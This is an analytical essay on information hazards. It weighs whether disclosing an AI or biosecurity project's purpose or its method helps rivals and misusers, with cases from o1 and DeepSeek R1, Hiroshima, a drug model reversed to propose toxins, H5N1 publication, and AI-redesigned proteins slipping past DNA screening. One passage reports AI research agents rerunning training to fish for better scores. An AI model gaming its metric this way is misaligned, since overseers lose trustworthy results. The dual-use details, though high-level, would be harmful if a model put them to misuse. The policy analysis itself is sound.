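One objection to giving o1 the credit is that DeepSeek had published the main algorithm behind R1 seven months before o1's release. Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeekMath*, introduced group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO. A model attempts the same question several times, and training compares each attempt with the others. The size of the push that an attempt receives is its "advantage":

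advantage = (score − average score) ÷ standard deviation of the scores.

Suppose a model attempts a question 16 times, the number DeepSeek later used for R1, and gets four answers right. A right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, so the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43. Each right answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training then makes the right answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely.

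A reader of this paper in February 2024 would have had little reason to expect R1. GRPO raised a small model's score on MATH from 46.8 to 51.7 per cent, a useful but modest gain. Shao and colleagues found that after training, the model's most common answer over many attempts was right more often, but the share of questions it could solve in at least one attempt hadn't grown. They concluded that training had made the model more consistent without enhancing its "fundamental capabilities". They proposed future work on tree search, better reward models that score each step, and algorithms that can cope with unreliable scores.

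DeepSeek used a simpler method for R1. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, applied GRPO to a far larger model and calculated the rewards by fixed rules. A mathematics answer had to match the known solution, code had to pass a set of tests, and the model had to put its reasoning inside markers. They avoided reward models for these tasks because, in long training runs, a model learns to exploit a reward model's flaws. An initial version, R1-Zero, had no examples of reasoning to imitate, yet its AIME accuracy rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent during training.

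GRPO probably wasn't decisive. In the supplement to the *Nature* version, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025), DeepSeek's researchers compared it with PPO, an algorithm public since 2017. PPO did much worse at its usual settings, but came close to GRPO after they tuned one setting. GRPO's main advantage was that it needed less computing and less tuning.

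The quality of the starting model mattered more. In Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models*, Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist who refereed the *Nature* paper, explains that if every attempt at a question is wrong, none earns a reward and the model learns nothing. With 16 attempts per question, a model that has a 1 per cent chance of answering correctly will get at least one right answer on only 15 per cent of questions (1 − 0.99¹⁶). At R1-Zero's initial AIME accuracy of 15.6 per cent, the figure is 93 per cent. This is a simplification, because real questions vary in difficulty, but it shows how a sound idea can fail on a weak model. A laboratory that had tried the idea a year or two earlier could reasonably have dropped it.

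DeepSeek's stronger base model, V3, came out in December 2024, so the company might have found that the method worked even if OpenAI had kept o1 secret. The public evidence can't rule this out. Unlike *DeepSeekMath*, though, OpenAI's graphs gave every competitor a reason to try reinforcement learning on its best model and to keep going after a poor start.

Doubt about the result seems a better explanation than lack of money for why rivals hadn't done this earlier. According to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, R1 cost the equivalent of $294,000 to train, on top of about $6 million for the base model. Failed experiments and salaries presumably added to that, but any large developer could afford the total.

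The o1 case therefore only partly supports the claim that purpose reveals more than method. Shao and colleagues were already trying to improve mathematical reasoning in February 2024, so learning that OpenAI had the same aim can't have told DeepSeek much. The valuable news was that large-scale reinforcement learning achieved it. OpenAI conveyed this outline of the method, and proof that it worked, in just a sentence and a few scores.

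R1 shows what a fuller disclosure adds. Huan Sun, an AI researcher at Ohio State University, told Scientific American that almost all work in 2025 on reinforcement learning in language models might have been inspired by R1 "one way or another". The outline of o1 had been enough for a few well-funded companies, but R1 gave university groups and smaller firms a recipe they could follow and weights to build on, so it is hard to say how much of its influence came from the recipe alone.

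### Whether DeepSeek copied o1's answers

If DeepSeek had trained R1 on o1's answers, its quick catch-up would show little about the value of knowing that a direction works. Training one model on another's output is called distillation. Nolan (2025), in *DeepSeek used OpenAI’s model to train its competitor using ‘distillation’*, reported that David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, had spoken of "substantial evidence" that DeepSeek had done this. Sacks gave no details, and OpenAI declined to give any when Nolan asked. The allegation appeared within a day or so of Chen's remark about independent discovery.

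DeepSeek's researchers told the referees of the *Nature* paper that R1 had not learned from reasoning examples generated by OpenAI's models. They acknowledged that the web pages in V3's training data contained many answers written by those models, and that V3 might have learned from them indirectly. Most of this text presumably came from older chatbots, since o1 had been available for only about three months when V3 appeared and OpenAI hid o1's full reasoning. That text could have given R1 a better starting point, but it wouldn't account for the large gain during reinforcement learning.

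Lewis Tunstall, an engineer at the AI company Hugging Face and another of the referees, said he couldn't be completely sure that DeepSeek hadn't used OpenAI's examples. But he added that other laboratories' attempts to replicate R1 suggested the recipe was good enough without those examples. Although replication can't show what DeepSeek did, it does show that a rival could have reached this level of performance without copying, which is what matters for judging the value of the news.

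OpenAI still had good reason to hide the chains of thought. DeepSeek used R1's output to train six smaller models from other companies' Qwen and Llama families, and found that they reasoned well too. A rival with o1's full reasoning could have tried the same and skipped much of the reinforcement learning. Ordinary users could see which problems o1 solved, how much longer it took on hard ones, and summaries of its reasoning. This is roughly the kind of information that Greenblatt thinks helped rivals most, and OpenAI couldn't withhold it while selling access to the model.

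### Knowing only what to improve

The experiment by Owen and Bye at the research group Epoch AI is evidence against putting much weight on goals. They told two AI agents only that they had to beat an existing training technique. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 per cent of the gain that human researchers had made, and Claude Fable 5 achieved none of it.

Even Sol's result owed more to earlier methods than to a new idea. On a generous reading it would have reached 35 per cent, but Owen and Bye adjusted that figure because Sol's technique made training much slower. When progress stalled, both agents repeated nearly identical training runs to get a better-looking score by chance. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Knowing exactly which number to raise led the agents to game it.

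But the agents, unlike o1's rivals, had not been told which approach would work. Both groups knew what they wanted to improve, and the rivals had also learned that reinforcement learning on chains of thought worked at scale. The agents also had little computing power. At $2 per chip-hour, R1's $294,000 would buy 147,000 chip-hours, 49 times as many as each agent had. With two agents and one target paper, the experiment is also too small to support a general conclusion about goals.

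A later part of the experiment fits less well with the idea that confirmation makes researchers persist. Claude Fable 5.1 had probably seen the human paper during training, so it had reason to think the paper's method worked. It tried to implement the method, got several negative results and gave up. The laboratory with a failed trial did the same before the competitor's release, but confirmation should have kept Claude from giving up. An AI agent may be a poor guide to how a company would react, but the result suggests that confirmation helps only a team skilled enough to find its own mistakes.

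### Announcing a capability and withholding the model

OpenAI's rivals could at least use o1. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, could find serious software vulnerabilities, but withheld it from general release. Competitors learned that a model could do this, but most couldn't query it or train on its outputs, so they had less to learn from and fewer ways to check the announcement.

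Anthropic's later models in this line were hard to study even after a public release. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* describes how independent testers tried to evaluate Claude Fable 5, the safeguarded version of Claude Mythos 5. Fable 5 refused some prompts and passed others to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, so the testers couldn't easily tell which model they were measuring. A competitor trying to confirm what Mythos could do would have had the same trouble.

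It isn't clear how soon the announcement led anyone to catch up. Less than three months later, on 26 June, OpenAI gave a new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to selected partners. *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record* (Buntz, 2026) reported that it scored 88.8 on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of work on a computer's command line. That was a record, but OpenAI's previous model had scored 88.0, and the test doesn't measure skill at breaking into systems. The timing is as consistent with OpenAI's ordinary release schedule as with a reaction to Anthropic. Finding vulnerabilities depends heavily on coding skill, which every large developer was already trying to improve, so competitors may have been heading for this capability even without Anthropic's announcement.

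### Hiroshima and the Smyth Report

Proof that an atomic bomb could work and information about how to build one became public on different days. On 6 August 1945, hours after the bombing of Hiroshima, President Truman announced that the United States had used an atomic bomb. He said the programme had cost $2 billion and gave the location of its main plants. Every other government then knew that such a weapon was possible and roughly how much effort it had taken.

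On 12 August the US Army released the physicist Henry DeWolf Smyth's official account of the science, partly to settle what the project's scientists could discuss. The Smyth Report explained that plutonium could fuel a bomb, that reactors of uranium and graphite could produce plutonium, and which ways of separating uranium had worked on a large scale. Smyth left out the implosion design of the Nagasaki bomb and most of the chemistry and engineering. Like OpenAI's sentence about reinforcement learning, the report outlined a method, though in far more detail. A government starting from nothing could use it to avoid spending money on some approaches that would fail.

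The bombing of Hiroshima revealed that the atomic bomb existed. In *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950), the mathematician Norbert Wiener argued that this was the most important fact about the bomb that anyone could make public, because a scientist who knows that a problem has an answer is already about halfway to finding it.

British intelligence recorded something close to a test of this idea. In August 1945 it was holding ten German scientists at Farm Hall, a country house near Cambridge, with hidden microphones in the rooms. When they heard the news from Hiroshima, Werner Heisenberg, a leader of Germany's wartime nuclear research, at first refused to believe it. That evening he was still talking about needing roughly a ton of uranium-235. Eight days later, with access to newspapers but no laboratory, he gave the others a lecture that explained fairly well how the bomb worked and estimated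 the uranium needed in kilograms. The news had prompted him to redo a calculation that he could have done properly years earlier. He was still no nearer to having a bomb, which would have taken factories and thousands of workers.

The Soviet Union, by contrast, knew much of the method before it had proof that a bomb would work. It had run a small nuclear programme since 1943, and Klaus Fuchs, a physicist spying for it inside the American project, had described the plutonium bomb to his Soviet contact before Hiroshima. Yet Stalin waited until 20 August 1945, two weeks after the bombing, to put the work under a special committee with priority for money and labour. Soviet scientists tested their first bomb four years later, closely following the American design.

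Proof that the bomb worked may have led Stalin to act on information he already had, much as o1 may have led DeepSeek to make greater use of an algorithm it had already published. But the war in Europe had ended in May, which freed money and labour, and Hiroshima also showed Stalin the danger of the Americans having the only bombs. He might have ordered the same effort even if he had never doubted that a bomb would work. It is also hard to tell how much the Soviet programme gained from the Smyth report, because it had Fuchs's reports too.

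The two cases differ most in how much money a rival needed to act on the news. In 1945 very few governments could have paid for the factories. In AI, a developer that already has a good base model may need only a few hundred thousand dollars of extra training, so news that a direction works can bring in many more competitors.

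## When naming a danger points people towards it

OpenAI's rivals wanted better reasoning models before o1 came out, and Stalin had a nuclear programme before Hiroshima. Both learned that something they were already pursuing would work. A safety disclosure can also reach people who weren't pursuing what it describes, and the concern here is mainly about would-be misusers. They might reverse a developer's safety objective so that a system rewards the harm it used to penalise, or the disclosure might draw their attention to a harm they hadn't considered.

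### Reversing a safety objective

Some drug designers use software that proposes new molecules and scores them. A simple score is the predicted benefit minus the predicted harm. Changing the minus sign to a plus gives a score that rewards harm, as these three made-up candidates show.

| Candidate | Predicted benefit | Predicted harm | Benefit minus harm | Benefit plus harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
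| A | 7 | 1 | 6 | 8 |
| B | 8 | 6 | 2 | 14 |
| C | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |

Reversing the score moves B from last place to well ahead. Whoever changed the sign didn't need to know what makes a candidate harmful, because the software could already predict harm.

Researchers at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small American drug-discovery company, tried this on their own software in 2021. A Swiss government laboratory had invited them to speak at a conference on how new technology might affect the treaties against chemical and biological weapons. Their model normally rewarded molecules for predicted activity against a chosen target in the body and penalised them for predicted toxicity. The researchers made it reward toxicity as well, and steered it towards compounds resembling a known nerve agent. In under six hours, on the company's own server, the model produced 40,000 molecules that met their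 threshold. The researchers recognised several of these as known chemical weapons, none of which had been in the training data.

The figure of 40,000 sounds worse than it is, because it counts molecules that a model predicted to be toxic. The researchers didn't make any of them, or check whether anyone could. The known weapons on the list suggest that the predictions had some value, but they don't show how many of the other molecules would be poisonous. The researchers published the idea in 2022 but withheld some details of how they had predicted toxicity, though the journal's referees could see those details.

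The experiment separates the idea from the method unusually well. The company had spent years building the tools, and some of its projects had dealt with nerve poisons and a deadly virus, but the researchers wrote that they had never thought of misuse before the invitation. Once they had, the computing took less than a working day. Being told that the objective can be reversed is therefore very useful to a reader who already has such a model, and of very little use to one who doesn't.

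Language models can go wrong in the same way. In 2019, OpenAI researchers were training a small model to write text that people would rate highly, but a bug flipped the sign of the reward. They had told the raters to give very low marks to sexually explicit text, so the model learned to write nothing else. The researchers were asleep during the training and found out when it had finished. Reversing an objective sometimes takes more than changing one sign. According to their account, flipping the reward alone would usually have produced gibberish, but the bug also flipped a second term, which kept the text readable.

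Saying that a model penalises toxicity discloses its purpose but reveals little, since every drug designer wants to avoid poisons. The toxicity predictor would be more useful to someone looking for poisons, because it grades millions of candidates and so can guide a search. But the predictor is itself a trained model, so sharing it means releasing weights, which this comparison counts as neither purpose nor method. The fact that an objective can be reversed is therefore weaker evidence than it first seems that purpose reveals more than method.

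### The warning that al-Qaeda noticed

The best-known evidence that a warning can give an enemy an idea is a message that Ayman al-Zawahiri, who later led al-Qaeda, wrote to the group's military chief, Muhammad Atif, on 15 April 1999. Al-Zawahiri had been reading about biological weapons, and he wrote that al-Qaeda had learned of them only because "the enemy drew our attention" to the subject, by so often voicing worry about how easy they were to make. The message was on one of two computers that an American journalist bought in Kabul after the invasion of 2001.

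In the Combating Terrorism Center's *Revisiting Al-Qa`ida's Anthrax Program*, René Pita and Rohan Gunaratna think he may have meant William Cohen, the US defence secretary. In November 1997 Cohen held up a five-pound bag of sugar on television and said that the same amount of anthrax, spread over Washington, would kill half the city's population.

There are other explanations. George Tenet, a former director of the CIA, thought al-Qaeda became interested after 1995, when the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway. Al-Qaeda had also set up a committee on weapons of mass destruction in the early 1990s, well before Cohen's broadcast. *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2018) states without qualification that American concern about bioterrorism prompted the programme, which is probably too strong. The message is equally consistent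 with the weaker claim that al-Qaeda already wanted terrible weapons and the warnings turned its attention to one kind.

The programme began in May 1999 with a budget of $2,000 to $4,000. Its first scientist failed to obtain a dangerous strain and complained about the lack of money, and al-Zawahiri dismissed him in 2000. His successor, a former army captain with a bachelor's degree, worked in a laboratory in Kandahar until the invasion forced al-Qaeda to abandon it. He then tried to restart the work in Indonesia, but the man he approached at a research institute refused to help. Jamestown Foundation's *Al-Qaeda's WMD Strategy Prior to the U.S. Intervention in Afghanistan* credits the programme with more progress, including work on several agents, and an American commission concluded in 2005 that it had been further ahead than intelligence agencies thought. Even so, al-Qaeda never carried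 out a biological attack.

The warnings seem to have misled al-Zawahiri about how hard such weapons are to make. He had learned from them that production was simple, and a budget of a few thousand dollars suggests that he believed it, although even well-funded military programmes have struggled. Bostrom defines information hazards as arising only from true information, so this part of the warning doesn't count as one. An exaggerated warning may still be dangerous, because it can persuade someone to start who wouldn't have if they had known how hard it would be. In al-Qaeda's case it led to two years of wasted effort.

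A reader with more resources can do much more with a hint like this. Lewis and colleagues give the example of the Geneva Protocol of 1925, in which governments renounced the use of biological weapons. Japan inferred that Western powers thought such weapons were useful, then developed them and used them in the Second World War. Unlike al-Qaeda, Japan had the laboratories, army and large budget to act on its inference.

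### Publishing the finding and withholding the method

In 2011 an American advisory board had to decide which parts of a dangerous discovery to make public, and it treated the method as more sensitive than the finding. That September, the Dutch virologist Ron Fouchier had told a conference in Malta that his laboratory had made the H5N1 bird flu virus contagious between mammals. H5N1 has killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, but it doesn't spread reliably from person to person. Yoshihiro Kawaoka, working in Wisconsin and Tokyo, had reached a similar conclusion through a different experiment.

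The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity reviewed both papers before publication. In December 2011 it recommended that the journals publish the general findings but leave out the methods and other details that would let someone repeat the experiments. In March 2012, after reading revised versions, the board voted unanimously to recommend publishing Kawaoka's paper in full, and 12 to 6 to recommend the same for Fouchier's. Both papers had appeared by the end of June.

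Supporters of full publication argued that health officials needed to know which mutations to look for in wild viruses. Opponents feared that the same details would save a malicious person much of the work. The board had first planned to satisfy both sides by giving the details only to people who needed them, but officials couldn't quickly set up a system for sharing them with flu researchers around the world while keeping them from everyone else.

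The "finding" in this dispute included both the fact that the virus could become contagious between mammals and the mutations that made it so. The board wanted to release that fact but withhold the mutations and the methods. It judged that someone who knows only that a thing is possible can't do much with the knowledge. Nobody could test this judgement afterwards, because the details came out within months.

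The argument also drew a lot of attention to the research. Lewis and colleagues warn that late attempts to impose secrecy can reveal to bad actors which approaches experts fear most, and can attract scientists who want notoriety or citations. Fouchier had described his result to a hall full of virologists before December 2011, so by then the board could only keep his method secret.

Withholding the method also makes a claimed danger harder to check, as became clear two years later. American researchers reported a new type of botulinum toxin that existing antitoxins didn't neutralise. With the journal's agreement, they published the finding but withheld the toxin's genetic sequence, much as the board had wanted for H5N1. As a result, few other laboratories could study the toxin. When some finally received samples, they found that an existing antitoxin did work. For more than two years, a terrorist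 could have read the claim as a recommendation, while the public record lacked the data that would have corrected it.

### Whether ideas or skills are scarcer

Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at MIT, has argued for years that the most dangerous step is identifying which virus could cause a pandemic. He thinks enough people already have the general laboratory skills, so the public is protected mainly because nobody knows which virus to choose. If he is right, the H5N1 board was wrong, at least for future discoveries, because a published warning about a particular agent does more harm than a published technique.

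Lewis and colleagues make a narrower version of the argument. If only a few highly skilled people might misuse a fact, publishing it does little harm when it is easy to discover, because they probably know it already. If many unskilled people might misuse it, publishing even an easily discovered fact can be hazardous, because most of them would never have thought of it. Lewis and colleagues also compare a dangerous project to a puzzle in which the hardest piece to find is the most hazardous to publish. They say this piece could be an experimental result, but could just as well be tacit knowledge of how to carry out a technique.

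Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley and Kathleen Vogel, two scholars of past weapons programmes, think the obstacle is usually tacit knowledge. Biological work depends on skills that scientists learn from one another at the bench and seldom write down, so a laboratory with the right documents may still fail. In the Soviet programme, a new plant had written instructions from an older one but also needed some of its staff. Aum Shinrikyo had money, scientists and legal protection as a religion, but according to the Combating Terrorism Center, it obtained only a harmless vaccine strain of anthrax, which it then spread badly. Al-Zawahiri seems to have understood the problem, because in the message where he credits the warnings, he also urges Atif to find a specialist.

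A simple calculation shows where the two sides differ. Suppose that 10 skilled groups and 1,000 unskilled people want to cause harm. Nine in ten of the skilled groups would think of a certain danger unaided, and half of those with the idea could carry it out. Only one in 100 of the unskilled people would think of it, and only one in 10,000 of those with the idea could carry it out. Good instructions raise these chances of success to 80 per cent and one in 500. The expected number of successful attackers is then

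number of people × share who have the idea × chance of success.

| What is public | Skilled groups | Unskilled people |
|---|---|---|
| Neither idea nor instructions | 4.5 | 0.001 |
| Idea only | 5 | 0.1 |
| Instructions only | 7.2 | 0.02 |
| Both | 8 | 2 |

Publishing the instructions has the larger effect on the skilled groups, most of whom would have thought of the danger anyway. For the unskilled people, publishing the idea multiplies the expected number of attackers by 100, while publishing the instructions multiplies it by 20. In general, publishing the idea has the larger effect when the share of people who would think of it unaided is smaller than their chance of success without the instructions divided by their chance with them. That share is 1% for the unskilled people, against a ratio of 5%, and 90% for the skilled groups, against a ratio of 62.5%.

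A tiny number multiplied by 100 may still be tiny, though. In the table, the idea alone produces one successful unskilled attacker for every ten such dangers published, which is roughly Ouagrham-Gormley and Vogel's point. Esvelt in effect starts from the third row, because he thinks the skills and instructions are already widespread. From there, publishing the idea raises the expected number from 0.02 to 2. So they disagree less about how much the idea helps than about how hard the laboratory work is now.

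AI may be making Esvelt's starting point more realistic. Unlike a printed protocol, an assistant can answer questions while someone works and pass on some of what a colleague would. Anthropic found that its model could meaningfully help a person with basic technical training make a known weapon, which suggests that the barrier is lower than it was for al-Qaeda. Some barrier remains because a person still has to get materials and do the physical work.

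The evidence on tacit knowledge comes mostly from biology, and it applies less well to software. As Lewis and colleagues point out, one person can exploit a flaw in a banking program. The attacker needs no laboratory, can retry a failed attempt within seconds, and can increasingly have a model do the skilled part. In cybersecurity, instructions and even finished tools are easy to get, so a pointer to an unknown weakness is more valuable. General statements that hacking is dangerous give attackers almost no help, since every attacker has already had that idea.

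### A published weakness with restricted data

The system that the H5N1 board lacked now exists on a small scale. Companies that make custom DNA compare each order with a list of dangerous sequences. In *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues (2025) tested whether freely available AI software could redesign dangerous proteins so that this screening would miss them. The screening programs couldn't reliably detect the redesigned versions. The researchers then helped develop and install patches, which greatly improved detection of the versions most likely to work like the originals.

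Bruce Wittmann and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft had found the weakness about two years before they published it. According to The Tech (2025), MIT's student newspaper, they prepared an early version of the paper with the biochemist David Baker for a workshop in October 2023. They submitted AI-written genetic codes for a known toxin to four companies, and virtually all the potentially harmful ones passed. The biosecurity lead at the US National Security Council brought the paper to the workshop and told them they probably didn't want to distribute it.

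When *Science* published the study in October 2025, anyone could read that the weakness had existed and that AI design tools could exploit it. But a non-profit organisation, the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science, stores the sensitive data and software and decides who may have them, with different levels of access for different material. Microsoft gave it an endowment to keep doing so permanently. Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* describes this as the first time, to the company's knowledge, that a leading journal had formally endorsed tiered access for an information hazard.

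The H5N1 board proposed the same split in 2011, with the finding public and the details restricted. The split was easier to defend here because patches had removed much of the weakness by the time misusers read about it, whereas no comparable fix could protect the world's population from a new flu. A misuser can still learn from the announcement to look for a company that hasn't updated its software, but it also gives every such company a reason to update. A commentator for the Science Media Centre, which collects experts' reactions to new research, thought the important thing was that scientists had recognised the problem early.

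The two-year delay may have mattered as much as the restrictions on data. In an essay on risky ideas in biology, Crawford, Adamson and Ladish point out that telling one key researcher can sometimes bring almost all the benefit of sharing an idea while avoiding most of the risk. Wittmann and colleagues did something similar by first telling the people who could repair the screening. Secrecy about a weakness works best when it has an end date, because the idea becomes much less useful to an attacker once the weakness is repaired. A company that tests its own AI model for dangerous abilities often can't offer readers the same reassurance, because it may have no repair to announce.

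### Lists of what developers leave out

A developer can also try to keep a dangerous skill out of a model by removing the relevant training data. *Protein design, generative AI and biological security* (2026) includes restricted training data in a table of possible safeguards for protein-design software. A developer that announces what it removed discloses something about the model's purpose, because it names something the model is not for. People who want a model with the dangerous skill can also use the announcement to choose training data, since the developer excluded what it thought would help.

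How much a disclosure helps a misuser depends on how specific it is. A misuser learns nothing new from an announcement that a company removed hacking material. A list naming particular viruses or sequences would be closer to what Esvelt fears. DNA-screening companies have the same difficulty with their databases, which must contain the sequences they are meant to catch. SecureDNA, a free screening system that Esvelt helped to found, avoids the problem by comparing customers' orders with its database while both are encrypted. *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (2026) explains that this stops anyone from mining the database for "a roadmap of dangerous sequences".

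The clearest recent example of an announced exclusion comes from Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer that releases its models' weights. Moonshot noticed that its models got better at exploiting software flaws with more training. In October 2026 it announced that it had removed cyberattack material from the training of a new model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, while keeping general coding tasks. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) quotes Moonshot as saying it didn't want to release weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability".

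Moonshot also published the effect of the removal, which developers rarely do. It trained a similar version without the removal and tested both versions in the same way on exploiting real software flaws. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, also reported the scores of two other models.

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the previous model | 33.3% |
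| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, without the cuts | 90.5% |

The cuts doubled the share of tasks that the model failed, from 9.5 to 19 per cent, and dropped it from ahead of DeepSeek's model to behind it. But the version without the cuts had improved on Kimi K3 by 57.2 points, and the cuts removed only 9.5 of those, about a sixth. Most of the gain must have come from something other than what was cut, presumably general coding skill.

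Maier (2026) reports in the newsletter article *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot traced the model's hacking ability to security-related text in the mid-training data and security tasks in reinforcement learning. He concludes that nobody deliberately trained the model to hack. That seems generous, since somebody chose to include the security tasks, though perhaps to help defenders.

The weights are the valuable part of this release for someone who wants to misuse the model. With enough computing power, that person could train the model further on the kind of material Moonshot removed, and would hardly have needed Moonshot to suggest it. The announcement names a category and two stages of training but doesn't identify any files or tasks.

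A rival developer learns more. The comparison suggests that a company can build a model that is very good at hacking without collecting much hacking material, if it trains the model heavily on ordinary code. That lesson counts as method because it is about how to build a model, even though it came from a safety measure. A rival that wants to build a coding model that can't hack learns from the same figures that filtering the data won't be enough.

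The comparison gives an overseer an estimate of how much removing the dangerous data reduced the danger, which a promise to remove it would not. When it announced the model, Moonshot planned to publish the weights by 4 November, which would let outsiders test the released model. They still couldn't repeat the comparison without the uncut version, and releasing that would defeat the purpose of the cuts.

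## What safety tests and red-team priorities reveal

Moonshot disclosed its model's hacking ability by publishing a test score, as most large developers now do for skills they consider dangerous. The report published with a score usually shows what danger the developer fears, how it tested for that danger, and how capable a model has to be before the developer starts to worry. People who want to misuse a model and rival developers can read these reports as easily as overseers can, so developers have to decide how much of each test to describe.

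### One virology test, from threat model to score

Anthropic's September 2026 system card is detailed enough to follow one test from beginning to end. The test starts with a threat model called CB-1, the danger that someone with, for example, an undergraduate science degree could use a model to make a known chemical or biological weapon. A misuser learns almost nothing from this disclosure, because governments have worried about the danger in public for decades, but an analyst learns that Anthropic is concerned about amateurs as well as the well-funded teams seeking to develop new weapons in its second threat model, CB-2.

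Testers next choose a capability that would matter to amateurs. If tacit knowledge is the main obstacle, as Ouagrham-Gormley and Vogel think, one is explaining why an experiment failed. The Virology Capabilities Test, which the testing organisation SecureBio developed with the Center for AI Safety, measures this skill. The choice of capability reveals more than the threat model does, because it identifies an obstacle that the testers think AI could remove. Someone who had given up on a project for lack of skilled help might take that choice as a reason to try again.

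The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) covers a different model but uses the July 2026 version of the same test. It says the test has 279 questions, 172 of them with images, and that they leave out explicitly hazardous material. Anthropic doesn't reproduce any of the questions in its account of the result. Publishing them all would show attackers which laboratory problems virologists find hard, but it would probably do more damage to the test, since later models could learn the answers in training.

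Anthropic counts a score as notable if it reaches 22.1 per cent, the average of the human experts who took the test. Claude Mythos 5.1 scored 58 per cent. This is probably the most useful fact for someone planning misuse, because it suggests the model gives better troubleshooting advice than many specialists. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that people with little training in biology could match or beat experts on some computer-based tasks when a model helped them, and it describes this result as a potential attention hazard. The researchers published it anyway, without operational details, because they thought hiding it would hold back work on safeguards.

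A rival can't conclude much from small differences in score. Claude Mythos 5 beat Claude Opus 5 by 59 per cent to 55 when Anthropic ran the test with its recently updated software, but Opus 5 had won by 59 to 56 with the old software.

Anthropic considered the virology score alongside other evidence and judged that Mythos 5.1 may have crossed the CB-1 threshold, so it applied the matching safeguards. Biologists on its red team rated the model's help at a median of 2 out of 4, meaning that it saves an expert time and fills gaps in neighbouring fields, and one chemist gave it 0. An overseer who saw only the virology score would think the model more capable than the red team did.

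### The Frontier Model Forum's three tiers

The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*, published in March 2025, proposes who should see each part of a biological test. The Forum is an industry group whose members include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Its middle tier, "trusted networks", includes government agencies, known researchers and other developers. The table sorts most of the Forum's categories into purpose, method and results.

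| Who may see it | Purpose | Method | Results |
|---|---|---|---|
| The public | Research question, scientific domain | Outline of the test, sample tasks, way of analysing the scores | Main findings, scores on public tests |
| Trusted networks | Full threat models | Detailed test methods, ways of enhancing the model | Detailed interpretation |
| The developer and a few others who need to know | | Training data, private test sets | Specific vulnerabilities |

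In every column, the Forum treats information as more sensitive the more detailed it is, whether it concerns purpose or method. The statement "we tested whether the model can troubleshoot virology experiments" can be shared with everyone, but a step-by-step account of how a particular group might carry out an attack can't. The most restricted tier has no purpose category of its own, although the Forum adds that full threat models for the most severe threats should also stay mostly private.

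The Forum gives misuse, attention hazards and commercial secrecy as reasons to keep training data private. Its members compete with each other, so they would presumably want this rule even if the data were harmless. But the Forum allows a developer to announce that it has excluded a whole category of data, such as virology, which is roughly what Moonshot did with cyberattack material.

The experts the Forum consulted disagreed most visibly about model enhancements, such as extra tools or fine-tuning that bring out a model's full ability. Many wanted developers to publish these methods, because a low score may only mean the testers didn't try hard enough. Others feared that people would copy them to misuse models. The Forum suggested publishing the hours spent on enhancement, or the general approach, and restricting the rest. The tiers were meant to be preliminary, but the Forum's *Publications*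 page, which runs to July 2026, lists no revised version.

### When withholding gives the result away

For eight of the Forum's 18 categories, the right tier can depend on the result. For example, a report should normally name the models it tested, but not if one of them has an unfixed weakness that would make an attack much easier. If a model has crossed a danger threshold, the developer may publish little more than the overall level of risk. Some experts told the Forum that a developer should be more open than usual when it claims that a model lacks a dangerous ability, because outsiders need to check the claim and the results should contain little that could be misused.

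This rule makes sense for each report on its own, but readers who know the rule can learn from a missing section. Suppose they think there is a 10 per cent chance that a new model has some dangerous ability, and that developers always withhold the details of a dangerous result. If developers always publish the details of harmless results, a missing section means that the model is dangerous. If they also withhold a fifth of harmless results, for commercial reasons, a missing section raises the probability to 36 per cent (0.1 divided by 0.28). The probability stays at 10 per cent only if developers withhold the details of every result.

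A developer can keep its silence from revealing a test's result by deciding beforehand which details it will withhold and keeping to that decision. But the public then also loses the details of harmless results, which some of the Forum's experts most wanted to see. The more a developer publishes about harmless results, the more its silence about other results reveals, and I see no way for a purely public report to avoid this trade-off.

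A gap often reveals little because the developer has already announced the main finding. Anthropic removed many of its internal measures of how much AI speeds up its research from the public version of its August 2026 risk report, but said that they show no sustained doubling of the pace. The danger is greater when a gap is specific. The Forum suggests that a developer may sometimes want to hide which branch of biology it tested. If last year's report listed four branches and this year's lists three, anyone with both reports can tell which is missing. The omission is then an attention hazard because it points to a subject that experts thought too dangerous to mention.

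### STREAM and the independent witness

Overseers also can't tell from a vague report whether a reassuring score means anything. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) proposed a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests, after consulting 23 experts from government, companies, universities and civil society. It has 28 criteria, and a report earns one point, half a point or nothing on each. The standard grades only the reporting, so a thorough account of a bad test can still score well.

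The first criterion requires a developer to state the threat model behind each test, including the type of attacker, the route to harm and the AI capability that would help. This is compatible with the Forum's advice to keep full threat models within trusted networks, because STREAM asks for much less detail. Its sample answer describes a small group of novices with about $15,000 to spend, for whom specialised laboratory techniques are a major barrier. That is about as specific as Anthropic's CB-1, and an attacker would learn little from it.

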